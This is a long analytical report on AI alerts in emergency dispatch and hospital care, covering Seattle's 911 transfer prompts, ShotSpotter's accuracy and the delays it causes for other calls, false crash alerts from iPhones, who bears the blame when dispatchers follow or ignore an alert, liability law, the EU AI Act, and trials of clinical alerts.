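When Beekman asked about AI and 911 for the June article, a spokesperson for Mayor Katie Wilson said the administration was developing a public framework for using AI and would also develop a way to reassess uses the city had already authorised. Lombard promised that the department would be open about AI in future, and gave a planned note-taking tool for crews as an example.

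Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers that tool, which is also from Corti and transcribes what crews and patients say during an examination. Crews are supposed to inform patients before using it and leave it off if a patient objects, and they check the text before copying anything into the medical record. The assessment does not cover the prompts on 911 calls. Patients therefore have more say over software that helps with paperwork than over software that can influence whether they get an ambulance. A notice on the department's website would avoid the delay of asking permission at the start of an emergency call.

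AMR settled the Hogan lawsuit during the summer. Legal experts say the confidential agreement limits what the public can learn from the case, according to EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026).

The city council's public safety committee questioned fire officials in September 2026. Scoggins repeated that dispatchers, not the AI, decide whether to transfer a caller, and Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed that approach. Committee chair Bob Kettle was more concerned about what happens after the transfer. He pointed out that the city could not know whether Hogan's wait was unusual, because it no longer tracked waits like hers. Scoggins replied that these callers had lower-level problems and were "now out of our system", which left the tracking to AMR.

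Kettle wants the city to track waits for ambulances that nurses order, and to consider setting time limits. Beekman reports that some other cities with nurse lines do both. But AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before the contract expires. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked.

Tracking what happens to transferred callers would make the prompts safer even if the software stayed the same, because the city could see when a transfer had gone wrong. Human control over each transfer is a weaker safeguard without tracking, because a dispatcher who never learns that a transferred caller waited ten hours has no reason to treat the next prompt differently.

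Officials also told the committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme's effectiveness, but gave no details. Sayre is a professor there as well as the department's medical director, so the evaluation will be more convincing if other people run it. It should also measure what happened to callers, since the department already knows how many were transferred.

When the 2019 memo became public in November, experts called on the department to suspend the prompts until it had completed a public evaluation. A suspension could also help the evaluation. If transfers fell soon after the prompts stopped and rose again when they returned, the prompts would be much more likely to have caused the earlier increase.

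## Gunshot and crash alerts that dispatchers must act on

Seattle's dispatchers can ignore a prompt, but dispatchers must act on some other alerts. In Chicago, they had to send police whenever a network of microphones picked up apparent gunfire. Some 911 centres also check every call that a phone or watch makes after a suspected car crash. If alerts change so little mainly because dispatchers are reluctant to act on them, these compulsory alerts should achieve much more.

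### From a loud noise to a police car

SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system uses microphones on buildings and streetlights to detect gunfire. An algorithm picks out sounds that resemble shots, and the system locates them by comparing the time and angle at which each sound reached several sensors. A SoundThinking employee then listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and either dismisses the sound or sends the police an alert. The process should take less than a minute, according to Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned.

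Chicago had ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts until September 2024. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a police analyst reported each alert to the city's emergency centre, where call-takers answer the phones and separate dispatchers assign officers. Police orders required "an immediate dispatch" with the same priority as a gun crime in progress. Dispatchers could not weigh a doubtful alert against the callers already waiting, although the company's reviewer could stop a false one.

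Most of these alerts give dispatchers new information. During a year-long pilot in Durham, North Carolina, police received 1,447 notifications of gunfire in the covered area. Duke Law's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024) reports that 57% came from ShotSpotter alone, 28% from 911 callers alone and 15% from both. Roughly four in five ShotSpotter alerts therefore had no matching 911 call. In Copenhagen, by contrast, dispatchers themselves recognised more than nine in ten of the flagged cardiac arrests. If the gunshot alerts are correct, a lack of new information is not the problem here.

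### Is ShotSpotter 97% accurate or 10%?

The company and its critics give very different figures for accuracy, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | Period | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth Economics | 2022, all customers | 97.6% accurate, 0.36% false alerts | Errors that police reported and SoundThinking confirmed |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | January 2020 to May 2021 | 4,556 of 50,176 alerts (9.1%) | Alerts after which police recorded evidence of a gun crime |

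The Inspector General's figure rises to 10.9% if it leaves out the 8,346 alerts for which nobody recorded an outcome.

If officers answer an alert and find an empty street, they cannot tell whether someone fired a gun and left or a car backfired, so they have little reason to report an error. The company then counts the alert as correct, while the Inspector General counts it as one without evidence. Edgeworth tested whether customers who seldom report errors had inflated the result, and found that they changed it by less than one percentage point. But the test only assumed that those customers reported errors as often as slightly more active ones, so it could not show how many false alerts go unreported across all customers.

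Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, also commissioned by the company, objects to using missing police reports as a measure of accuracy. The objection is sound, since real gunfire often leaves nothing for police to find. It applies equally to New York, where a city audit found that police could not confirm 80% to 92% of alerts in the eight months it reviewed, according to ASIS International. SoundThinking (2024) replied that its New York contract requires 90% accuracy and that it had met this requirement "a majority of the time".

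The share of Chicago alerts that were correct could therefore be almost anywhere between 10% and 99%. Arrest rates give a hint of where. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) found that about 2.2% of ShotSpotter dispatches led to an arrest, compared with 3.5% of gun-related 911 calls before the system arrived. The 911 figure includes reports of a person with a gun, who may be easier to find than someone who has fired and fled. Alerts seem less productive than calls, but the gap is much smaller than the 10% figure might suggest.

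ShotSpotter also misses shootings. Type Investigations (2024) examined police data and found that 41% of fatal and non-fatal shootings in Chicago's covered area triggered no alert during the period studied. Some may have happened indoors, where the system is not intended to work.

### How quickly police reach gunfire

For the largest evaluation, Piza, Mohler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, used location data from patrol cars in Kansas City and Chicago. They compared average arrival times after alerts and after 911 calls:

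| Type of incident | Kansas City, alert | Kansas City, 911 call | Chicago, alert | Chicago, 911 call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shots fired | 267 s | 391 s | 139 s | 149 s |
| Non-fatal shooting | 428 s | 383 s | 85 s | 95 s |
| Fatal shooting | 140 s | 418 s | 63 s | 60 s |

Officers usually arrived sooner after an alert, but in Chicago the difference was ten seconds at most. These times start when the car first comes within 500 metres of the scene, so they exclude any head start from an alert that came before the first phone call and any wait for a free officer.

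Requiring dispatchers to act on alerts did not fully determine what officers did next. In Chicago, location data showed a police car stopping at the scene after 74% of alerts for shots fired, compared with 61% of equivalent 911 calls. The method may miss brief stops, but some officers may have driven past, looked around and left. Topper and Ferrazares found that ShotSpotter investigations took an average of 20 minutes, while gun-related 911 calls had taken about 65.

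### What happened to other callers

Topper and Ferrazares studied nearly 3.6 million top-priority 911 calls in Chicago from 2016 to 2022. Districts got ShotSpotter at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in response times in districts where the system had started with the change in districts that did not yet have it or never got it. This comparison controls for lasting differences between districts and for changes that affected the whole city.

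With ShotSpotter in place, dispatchers took 64 seconds longer to find a free officer, 23% above the average. Officers took about 104 seconds longer to arrive, a 13% increase. The published version, Topper and Ferrazares (2026), focuses on calls unrelated to gunfire and reports nearly the same delays.

The alerts probably delayed dispatch by using up officers' time. Once all 12 districts had the system, Chicago sent officers to about 70 alerts a day, which took roughly 75 hours of their time. Dispatch delays were larger on days when a district had fewer officers (27%) than on days when it had more (14%). Arrival times barely changed during the day shift, when there were the fewest alerts.

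Each extra alert in a district added about six seconds to that day's average time to dispatch and eight seconds to the average arrival time. A district had around 73 top-priority calls a day, so one alert added close to ten minutes to those callers' combined wait. If one alert in eleven leads to evidence of a gun crime, as in the Inspector General's data, callers waited a combined extra hour and three-quarters or so for each alert that led to such evidence.

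That estimate depends on each additional alert adding the same delay. Covered districts averaged six alerts a day, which at eight seconds each would delay arrivals by 48 seconds, less than half of the 104 seconds. Either the relationship is more complicated or something else also slowed the police. Chicago opened new police analysis centres around the same time, for instance, although adjusting for them did not change the result. Arrival times were missing for 45% of the calls, but dispatch times were complete and also showed a delay.

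Some of the delayed calls were requests for emergency medical help, which police reached 69 seconds later. Chicago's ambulance crews are supposed to wait for police if a scene may be dangerous. The researchers did not measure whether any patients died as a result.

After Chicago switched off ShotSpotter, police responded to top-priority calls an average of 4.2 minutes faster in beats (small patrol areas) that previously had sensors, according to UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. That gain is more than twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attribute to the system, so other changes probably contributed. Brian Hopkins, who chairs the city council's public safety committee, told Axios that there was no proof of causation (*Chicago pols clash over shot detection report*, 2026).

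SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that response times also improved in beats without sensors, and attributes the remaining difference to the season. The company's monthly figures show that beats with sensors were on average 0.7 minutes slower than the others in the six months before the shutdown month, and 1.7 minutes faster in the five months after it. That relative gain of 2.4 minutes could be seasonal, but one year of data cannot separate the effect of winter from that of the shutdown.

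### Evidence, arrests and shootings

ShotSpotter helped police collect evidence. Piza and colleagues compared covered streets in Kansas City with a weighted mix of other streets that had followed similar trends before the system arrived. Police collected 30.4% more ballistic evidence and recovered 11.2% more guns on the covered streets, although the difference in guns fell just short of statistical significance. A separate analysis compared individual shootings in covered and uncovered areas. According to Piza's summary, police in both cities studied recovered more guns in covered areas, especially after fatal shootings, but did not solve a larger share of gun crimes.

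Arrests did not rise either. Topper and Ferrazares found no lasting change in gun-related arrests in Chicago, and arrests after top-priority 911 calls fell by 9%. About 3% of these calls lead to an arrest, so the fall amounts to roughly one fewer arrest for every 400 calls. It came from calls that did not involve guns, which fits the explanation that officers arrived too late to find the suspect. A policy brief from the University of Michigan (2026) cites a Detroit study that found no effect on arrests for homicides or non-fatal shootings. Kinchen (2026) reports in *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program* that the city nevertheless narrowly renewed its contract in June.

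Neither evaluation found that ShotSpotter reduced shootings. Piza and colleagues estimated more shootings in covered areas of Chicago than in comparison areas, but Piza summarizes the system as having no effect. The city had introduced ShotSpotter first in its most violent districts, so a higher count there is weak evidence that the system caused harm.

The system might still save people who have already been shot, because Chicago's police give first aid and can use tourniquets. Hecke (2026), in *Study*, describes a November working paper that compared more than 41,000 shooting victims, looking at shootings near the borders between covered and uncovered districts. Victims on the covered side were less likely to die, equivalent to about 49 fewer deaths a year. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers calculated that settling the question by the usual statistical standards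 would take about 87 years of Chicago data.

They argue that a city should not wait for that. The contract cost about $9 million a year, and the US government values preventing one death at $13.6 million, so preventing one death a year would cover the cost. They estimated a 99.6% probability that the benefits outweighed the costs if ShotSpotter did not cause more shootings, and a probability as low as 70% if it might have. This is a reasonable way to decide under uncertainty, but a full calculation would also include the harm to other callers who waited longer for the police.

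### Phones that mistook skiing for car crashes

Apple introduced crash detection in 2022 with the iPhone 14 and new watches. The devices use motion, location, air pressure and sound data to detect a severe crash. They then set off an alarm and, unless the user cancels within 20 seconds, call 911 with a recorded message and the location.

Skiers soon set off many false calls, partly because a chairlift ride and a fast run that ends in a sudden stop can resemble a drive that ends in a crash, as a local official explained in Cowboy State Daily's *Colorado 911 Centers Getting Besieged With iPhone False Alarms At Ski Resorts* (2023). Skiers with phones deep in their pockets may also miss the alarm. An Ohio centre received 12 false calls from roller coaster riders in three weeks, according to University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022).

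The Colorado Sun (2022) reported that Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automated calls from its ski areas in one December weekend, none of them a real emergency. The county's monthly total rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. Dispatchers called every device back, and if nobody answered, ski patrollers checked the location. The dispatch centre's interim director, Trina Dummer, said this was diverting essential resources from people who needed them.

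Grand County, which also has ski areas, gave its dispatchers more discretion. They often screened the calls and called back only if something else suggested trouble, though screening risks missing an injured person. The sheriff found the 20 to 30 calls a day time-consuming but said they had not affected dispatch operations. Summit's director and Grand's sheriff may have judged the burden differently, but the contrast suggests that much of the burden came from the rule for answering the calls as well as from the device.

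Apple's November 2022 software update included unspecified "Crash Detection optimizations", according to MacRumors (2022), but Summit County's sheriff saw no improvement in December. Apple had told another Colorado centre that it hoped to release a fix in early 2023, but the published accounts of that winter do not show whether the fix worked.

The devices detected some real emergencies. In Vail, where dispatchers were getting about 20 automated calls a day, two iPhones called at the same moment because both owners were in a car crash. The director of the Pitkin County centre said watches had helped his team find fallen hikers and residents who needed help. The Vail case suggests that dispatchers could give priority to simultaneous calls from the same place, since a false alarm is less likely when two phones call together. These cases do not show how often the alerts were correct.

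### What compulsory response fixes

When dispatchers must act on every alert, none goes unanswered because a dispatcher distrusts it, overlooks it or is too busy to consider it. The service also learns the results of alerts that dispatchers might otherwise have dismissed. Because Chicago police had gone to every alert, the city's Inspector General could count how often they found evidence, although the outcome was missing for one alert in six.

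But false alerts then use capacity that other callers need, and the cost depends heavily on how busy the service already is. Imagine a centre with one dispatcher, where calls arrive at random, vary widely in length and take three minutes on average. If the dispatcher is busy for a share *r* of the time, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

$$\text{wait} = 3 \text{ minutes} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

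Two false calls an hour would raise *r* by ten percentage points. This would add about half a minute to the average wait in a quiet centre, where *r* goes from 20% to 30%, but five minutes in a busy one, where it goes from 70% to 80%. The figures are invented, but the pattern matches Chicago's, where delays were longest when officers were scarce.

The volume of alerts also matters. Following every cardiac arrest alert in Copenhagen would have increased urgent ambulance dispatches by 2.7%, whereas ShotSpotter added about 8% to the top-priority workload in covered districts. Topper and Ferrazares estimate that Chicago would have needed 36% more officers to remove the delay in arrivals.

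A less rigid rule would send officers immediately only when a 911 call supports the alert, and let dispatchers rank other alerts against waiting calls. In Durham, about one alert in five would have qualified for immediate dispatch. Chicago may be able to test such a rule, since CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city is revising its plan for a new gunshot detection trial. However, the rule might delay help for wounded people whom nobody has reported, who have the most to gain from an alert.

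## Who answers when an alert is ignored or followed

Under Chicago's rule, dispatchers who sent police to a car backfiring had followed orders, so nobody could reasonably blame them for the wasted trip. Most advisory AI instead leaves the decision to the dispatcher, who may later have to explain it. Unclear accountability is a plausible reason for ignoring alerts, but there is hardly any evidence for it from dispatch itself, and some of the evidence from medicine points the other way.

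### Blame and records in four cases

An alert can be correct or false, and the dispatcher can follow or ignore it. The likely consequences below are for an alert like Copenhagen's, which calls for an ambulance and a physician. They are inferences from how such systems work, since nobody has studied who gets the blame.

| Case | Who probably bears the blame | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alert, followed | Nobody | An alert and a prompt response |
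| Correct alert, ignored | The dispatcher, at least at first | A time-stamped warning, then harm to the patient |
| False alert, followed | The service, for its choice of threshold and protocol | An alert that explains the needless response |
| False alert, ignored | Nobody | An ignored alert that nobody has a reason to look up |

Dispatchers are most exposed to blame when they ignore a correct alert. Call recordings have always captured missed cardiac arrests, but a logged alert makes the mistake look avoidable. Radiology has the same problem. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the patient's images.

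Such a log can be unfair to the dispatcher. Copenhagen's dispatchers were nearly always right when they still doubted an alert after questioning the caller, but a complaint or lawsuit would start from one of the few times they were wrong. The log may also leave out the most important fact, that the dispatcher checked. If the dispatcher asks about breathing again and the caller wrongly says the patient is breathing, the software may record an ignored alert, and the repeated question is only in the audio.

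A dispatcher who follows a false alert can easily explain the decision. Any harm falls on another patient who needed the same physician, and that patient's family will probably not hear about the alert.

In Seattle, where the prompts suggest sending less help, a dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt can cite it in their defence if the caller comes to harm. The department does not penalise dispatchers for ignoring prompts, which at least removes one reason to follow a wrong one.

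### When it is safer to follow

Defensive compliance means following an alert to avoid blame, without believing it. Whether it protects a dispatcher depends on how often alerts are correct and on which mistakes come to light. Suppose that a needless response always earns the dispatcher a reproach of size *F*, and that ignoring a correct alert earns a larger one, *M*, if anyone finds out. With *p* as the probability that the alert is correct and *d* as the probability that someone finds out, following is the safer choice for the dispatcher if

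$$p \times d \times M > (1 - p) \times F$$

The table shows how many times worse *M* must be than *F* for this to hold, using the Copenhagen figures for *p* and two invented values for *d*.

| | Every ignored correct alert comes to light | One in ten comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Any alert (18% correct) | 4.6 times | 46 times |
| Alert the dispatcher still doubts after questioning the caller (3.4% correct) | 28 times | 281 times |

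A dispatcher who thinks being blamed for a death would be 100 times worse than being reproached for a wasted trip should therefore follow even doubtful alerts if the service reviews every ignored alert, but not if it reviews few. Ambulance crews in Copenhagen had no structured way to report back, so *d* was probably low. Auditing ignored alerts could raise compliance without changing the software, but staff would follow more false alerts as well as more correct ones.

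Dispatchers can also protect themselves by following the written protocol, but this helps them decide what to do about an alert only if the protocol covers alerts. The protocol in the Copenhagen trial did, so a dispatcher who wanted that protection should have acted on the alert. Where the protocol does not mention the software, a dispatcher who departs from it because of an alert takes a personal risk.

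### How mock jurors judge people who disagree with AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which US adults read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times higher, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

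Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers included physicians as well as laypeople. Higher ratings mean participants found the physician more reasonable.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–2024 |
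|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

All four groups were hardest on physicians who rejected advice to give the standard dose. A dispatcher who ignores an alert that the protocol says to follow is in a similar position. If the protocol's questions point away from cardiac arrest but the alert points towards it, the dispatcher is more like a physician who gets nonstandard advice. The later samples judged physicians about the same whether they accepted or rejected such advice, so neither the alert nor the protocol is clearly the safer choice for the dispatcher.

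However, the protocol does not fully protect someone who disagrees with the AI. Physicians in the first and last rows gave the same standard dose, but in the last row the AI had advised against it. Ratings in the last row were 1.22 points lower in the 2020 sample and 0.42 points lower in the 2023 US sample. Among German physicians the difference was 0.24 points, which could be due to chance. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the US result as a replication, and the pattern held, but the penalty was about a third as large as in 2020. Nearly half of the US participants dropped out or failed attention checks, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

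Two experiments about radiologists are closer to the case of a missed alert. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits over missed abnormalities. In one case, a radiologist had overlooked bleeding in the brain. Nearly 75% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleeding, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too and just over 56% when the story did not mention AI.

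Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. The share who sided with the patient after both had missed the bleeding fell from a half to a third. A dispatcher accused of ignoring an alert might similarly benefit if jurors knew that 82% of the alerts were false, but the service would need to have measured that figure and be willing to reveal it.

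The follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 participants one of two versions of the same brain scan case. In both, the AI flagged the bleeding. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result displayed, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did, about the same share as in the earlier experiment's version without AI. A record that the dispatcher assessed the call independently, then checked again after the alert, might therefore reduce the blame for a missed cardiac arrest.

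One of the researchers told Radiology Business, in *Medical malpractice and AI*, that several biases are "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI". This predicts that radiologists will follow AI to protect themselves, but the experiments measured how observers judged a fictional professional, and no participant had to make a decision about a patient.

The results apply only partly to dispatchers. Participants probably react to an ignored machine warning in much the same way whoever ignored it. But a dispatcher has only a few seconds to decide, with a frightened caller on the line, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan again. None of the stories involved an alert that was usually wrong, and all of them ended in harm, so they cannot show how people would judge a dispatcher who sent an ambulance that wasn't needed. The law also limits the comparison in the US, where many dispatchers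 are not liable for ordinary carelessness.

### Immunity for 911 staff in the US

State laws protect 911 staff to varying degrees. In North Carolina, 911 centres, their employees and their vendors are not liable for harm connected with taking calls or dispatching help, except for "gross negligence or wanton or willful misconduct", according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Limitation of liability*. Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary mistake. Pennsylvania's threshold is higher, with an exception only for willful or wanton misconduct, according to Justia's *2018 Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes* (2018). Tennessee specifically protects call-takers who give CPR instructions by telephone, according to *Emergency communications district boards* by MTAS, an advisory service for the state's municipalities. That protection would matter to a dispatcher who had a caller start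 CPR because of a false alert.

The U.S. *Wireless Communications and Public Safety Act of 1999* requires that 911 centres and their staff and vendors have at least as much protection from liability for mobile and internet calls as for other calls.

This immunity has limits. North Carolina waives it to the extent that liability insurance covers the claim. In 2016, the Illinois Supreme Court let a lawsuit over a poorly handled 911 call continue so that a lower court could consider whether the conduct was willful and wanton, according to AELE's *Law Library of Case Summaries*. An employer can also discipline a dispatcher who is immune from damages.

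A single ignored alert would seldom amount to gross negligence, particularly if most alerts are false. A centre that bought the software but never told staff what to do with it might face a greater legal risk. Law Enforcement Action Partnership's *Community Responder Liability Report* (2024), which advises cities on sending civilian teams to some calls, argues that written dispatch policies reduce the risk of gross negligence without creating extra liability. North Carolina's immunity also covers vendors, so a patient harmed by ordinary negligence by both the dispatcher and the software company might have nobody to sue.

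Florida law gives dispatchers a reason to follow their protocol rather than an AI alert. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) presume that dispatchers who use emergency medical dispatch protocols were not negligent, if their training and management meet certain standards. The protocol must also resemble national standards and be part of a training programme. Dispatchers can rely on this presumption if they ignore an alert and follow the protocol, but may lose it if they abandon the protocol because of an alert. A Florida centre could avoid this conflict by writing the alert into its protocol, as long as the protocol still resembled national standards.

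### Decision support or medical device

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, but a 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain diagnostic signals, it must work from medical information, it must advise a health care professional, and it must let that professional independently review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software.

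An alert like Copenhagen's would probably fail the last condition because it gave no reasons. Where call-takers are not health professionals, it would also fail the condition about who gets the advice. A company could still argue that its software is not a device at all because it sorts calls and does not diagnose patients. The distinction affects accountability because a company must produce evidence about its software's performance if the FDA regulates it. If the software is unregulated, the centre that buys it may have to measure the error rates itself.

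### The EU's rules for emergency calls

The EU regulates dispatch software more directly. Annex III of its AI Act lists as high-risk any system used to "evaluate and classify emergency calls" or to set priorities for dispatch, as quoted in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). The Copenhagen alerts and the Uppsala rankings would both be high-risk under this wording.

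The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies an assistant that listens to a live call for signs of a life-threatening emergency as high-risk, even though the call-taker makes the decision. The Copenhagen software closely resembles this example. A tool that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords is not considered high-risk. The Commission's interpretation may still change, since the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were out for comment in May.

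The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, here the emergency service. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must build in the necessary safeguards or specify measures for the service to carry out. The service must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises. Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. It does not require a record of why a dispatcher ignored an alert, which a fair review would need.

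The oversight rules reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14* require that the people in charge of an AI system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output in any particular situation. A rule like Chicago's, applied to dispatch software in the EU, would be hard to reconcile with the last requirement unless someone other than the dispatcher had the power to override the output.

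The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it does not mention disuse, the error that people usually suspect in Copenhagen. A provider could meet this requirement by warning dispatchers not to trust alerts too much, which would not help those who already ignore good ones. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise a different imbalance, the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. In a dispatch room, much of the bias probably depends on workload, training and feedback, which the service controls.

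None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes. The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes a grace period for systems already on the market, so software that a centre uses today may have longer. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. Only one, on quality management, was ready by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

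National law largely determines who must pay compensation when a patient dies after a dispatcher ignores an alert, and the Act does not settle the question. Dispatchers have the right to override the software, but they can still be blamed for doing so.

### Does fear of blame explain ignored alerts?

There seems to be no direct evidence that concerns about accountability affect whether dispatchers follow alerts. Neither the Copenhagen nor the Uppsala trial measured what dispatchers expected to happen if they followed or ignored the software. The ethical assessment in Copenhagen raised the possibility that staff saw the software as a way to expose their mistakes, but did not test it. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured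 sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. The survey does not show whether this uncertainty changes what radiologists do.

The juror experiments suggest that people who want to avoid blame should usually agree with the AI, particularly when agreement is part of standard practice. Fear of a lawsuit or an audit would therefore have given Copenhagen's dispatchers a reason to follow more alerts. Fear of blame could explain ignored alerts only if dispatchers worried more about needless responses, perhaps because a physician's crew would complain the same day, while a missed cardiac arrest might never come to light. This is possible, but nobody appears to have asked the dispatchers.

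Even then, the effect on recognition could not have been large, since dispatchers failed to recognise only 22 arrests after seeing an alert. Staff in Uppsala followed the ranking about four times in five even though they were free to disregard it, so people evidently take advice without being formally obliged to.

To test this explanation, a service could guarantee some teams in writing that dispatchers have done their duty, whatever happens to the patient, if they respond to an alert by asking again about breathing and act on the answer. Other teams would use the same software under the existing rules. The service could then compare how many correct and false alerts each group followed.

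## Hospital alert trials with and without benefit

Neither of the two live dispatch trials compared survival. Hospital researchers have run many more trials of advisory software, some large enough to compare deaths. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022) covers 39 randomised trials published by July 2021, including the Copenhagen one. The AI tool outperformed usual care in 30 of them. But most of these trials were small, and 15 were about endoscopy, where software typically marks a suspicious spot on a screen the doctor is already watching.

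Larger trials test the five explanations better, because they include a very accurate alert that did not help patients and a much less accurate one that apparently saved lives.

### A coloured icon on the patient list

Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes than the rules require, sometimes before the vital signs change much. Doctors may not notice this pattern. CONCERN, a machine-learning system, looks for it in the hospital's records and rates each patient's risk every hour as green, yellow or red. The rating appears as an icon on the patient list that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in. The icon does not interrupt them, and they can open it to see the details behind the prediction.

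Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly chose which of 74 units in four US hospitals would see the icon. The hospitals did not change their rules for responding to a deteriorating patient. The final paper came out in 2025. The hazard ratios below compare how quickly events occurred with and without the icon, and a ratio under 1 means fewer events with it.

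| First event during the stay | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Icon not shown (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

NEJM Journal Watch puts the benefit at one death avoided for every 250 patients. That may be too high, because the analysis followed each patient only until the first of these events. A patient who moved to intensive care and died there apparently counts as a transfer, not a death. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected in the icon group. If a third of the extra transferred patients later died in intensive care, about a third of the apparent benefit would disappear, and only an implausibly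 high death rate would remove all of it.

The result fits the idea that an alert needs to contain new information. The nurse at the bedside may already have been worried, but the icon made that worry visible to colleagues who could order treatment. The result also shows that an alert can work without interrupting people. The neurologists in the suicide-risk trial mostly overlooked a passive note, but ward staff check their patient list repeatedly, and patients usually deteriorate over hours.

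Other hospitals send the warning directly to a specialist team. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Software notified the rapid response team when a patient's score reached the highest category. The team attended 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3% before the system, and the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. This was a before-and-after comparison, and the hospitals had also trained staff and added other alerts, so it is uncertain how much the software contributed.

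### Kidney alerts that were almost always right

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It causes no symptoms at first, and fewer than half of hospital cases are noted in the patient's record. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested an alert for it at six US hospitals. The alert used the standard definition, a set rise in creatinine, rather than AI. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. Because the alert's rule was the definition itself, only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have the condition, and those errors came from the laboratory.

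The alert popped up whenever a doctor, nurse practitioner, physician assistant or anyone else who could write orders for the patient opened the record. A typical patient's alerts reached seven people. Each could agree or disagree with the diagnosis, add it to the patient's list of problems, or open a menu of blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans. The menu did not include treatments, and the alert did not flag anything specific to the patient, such as a drug that might be damaging the kidneys.

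| | Alert (3,059 patients) | No alert (2,971 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury recorded by the end of the stay | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |

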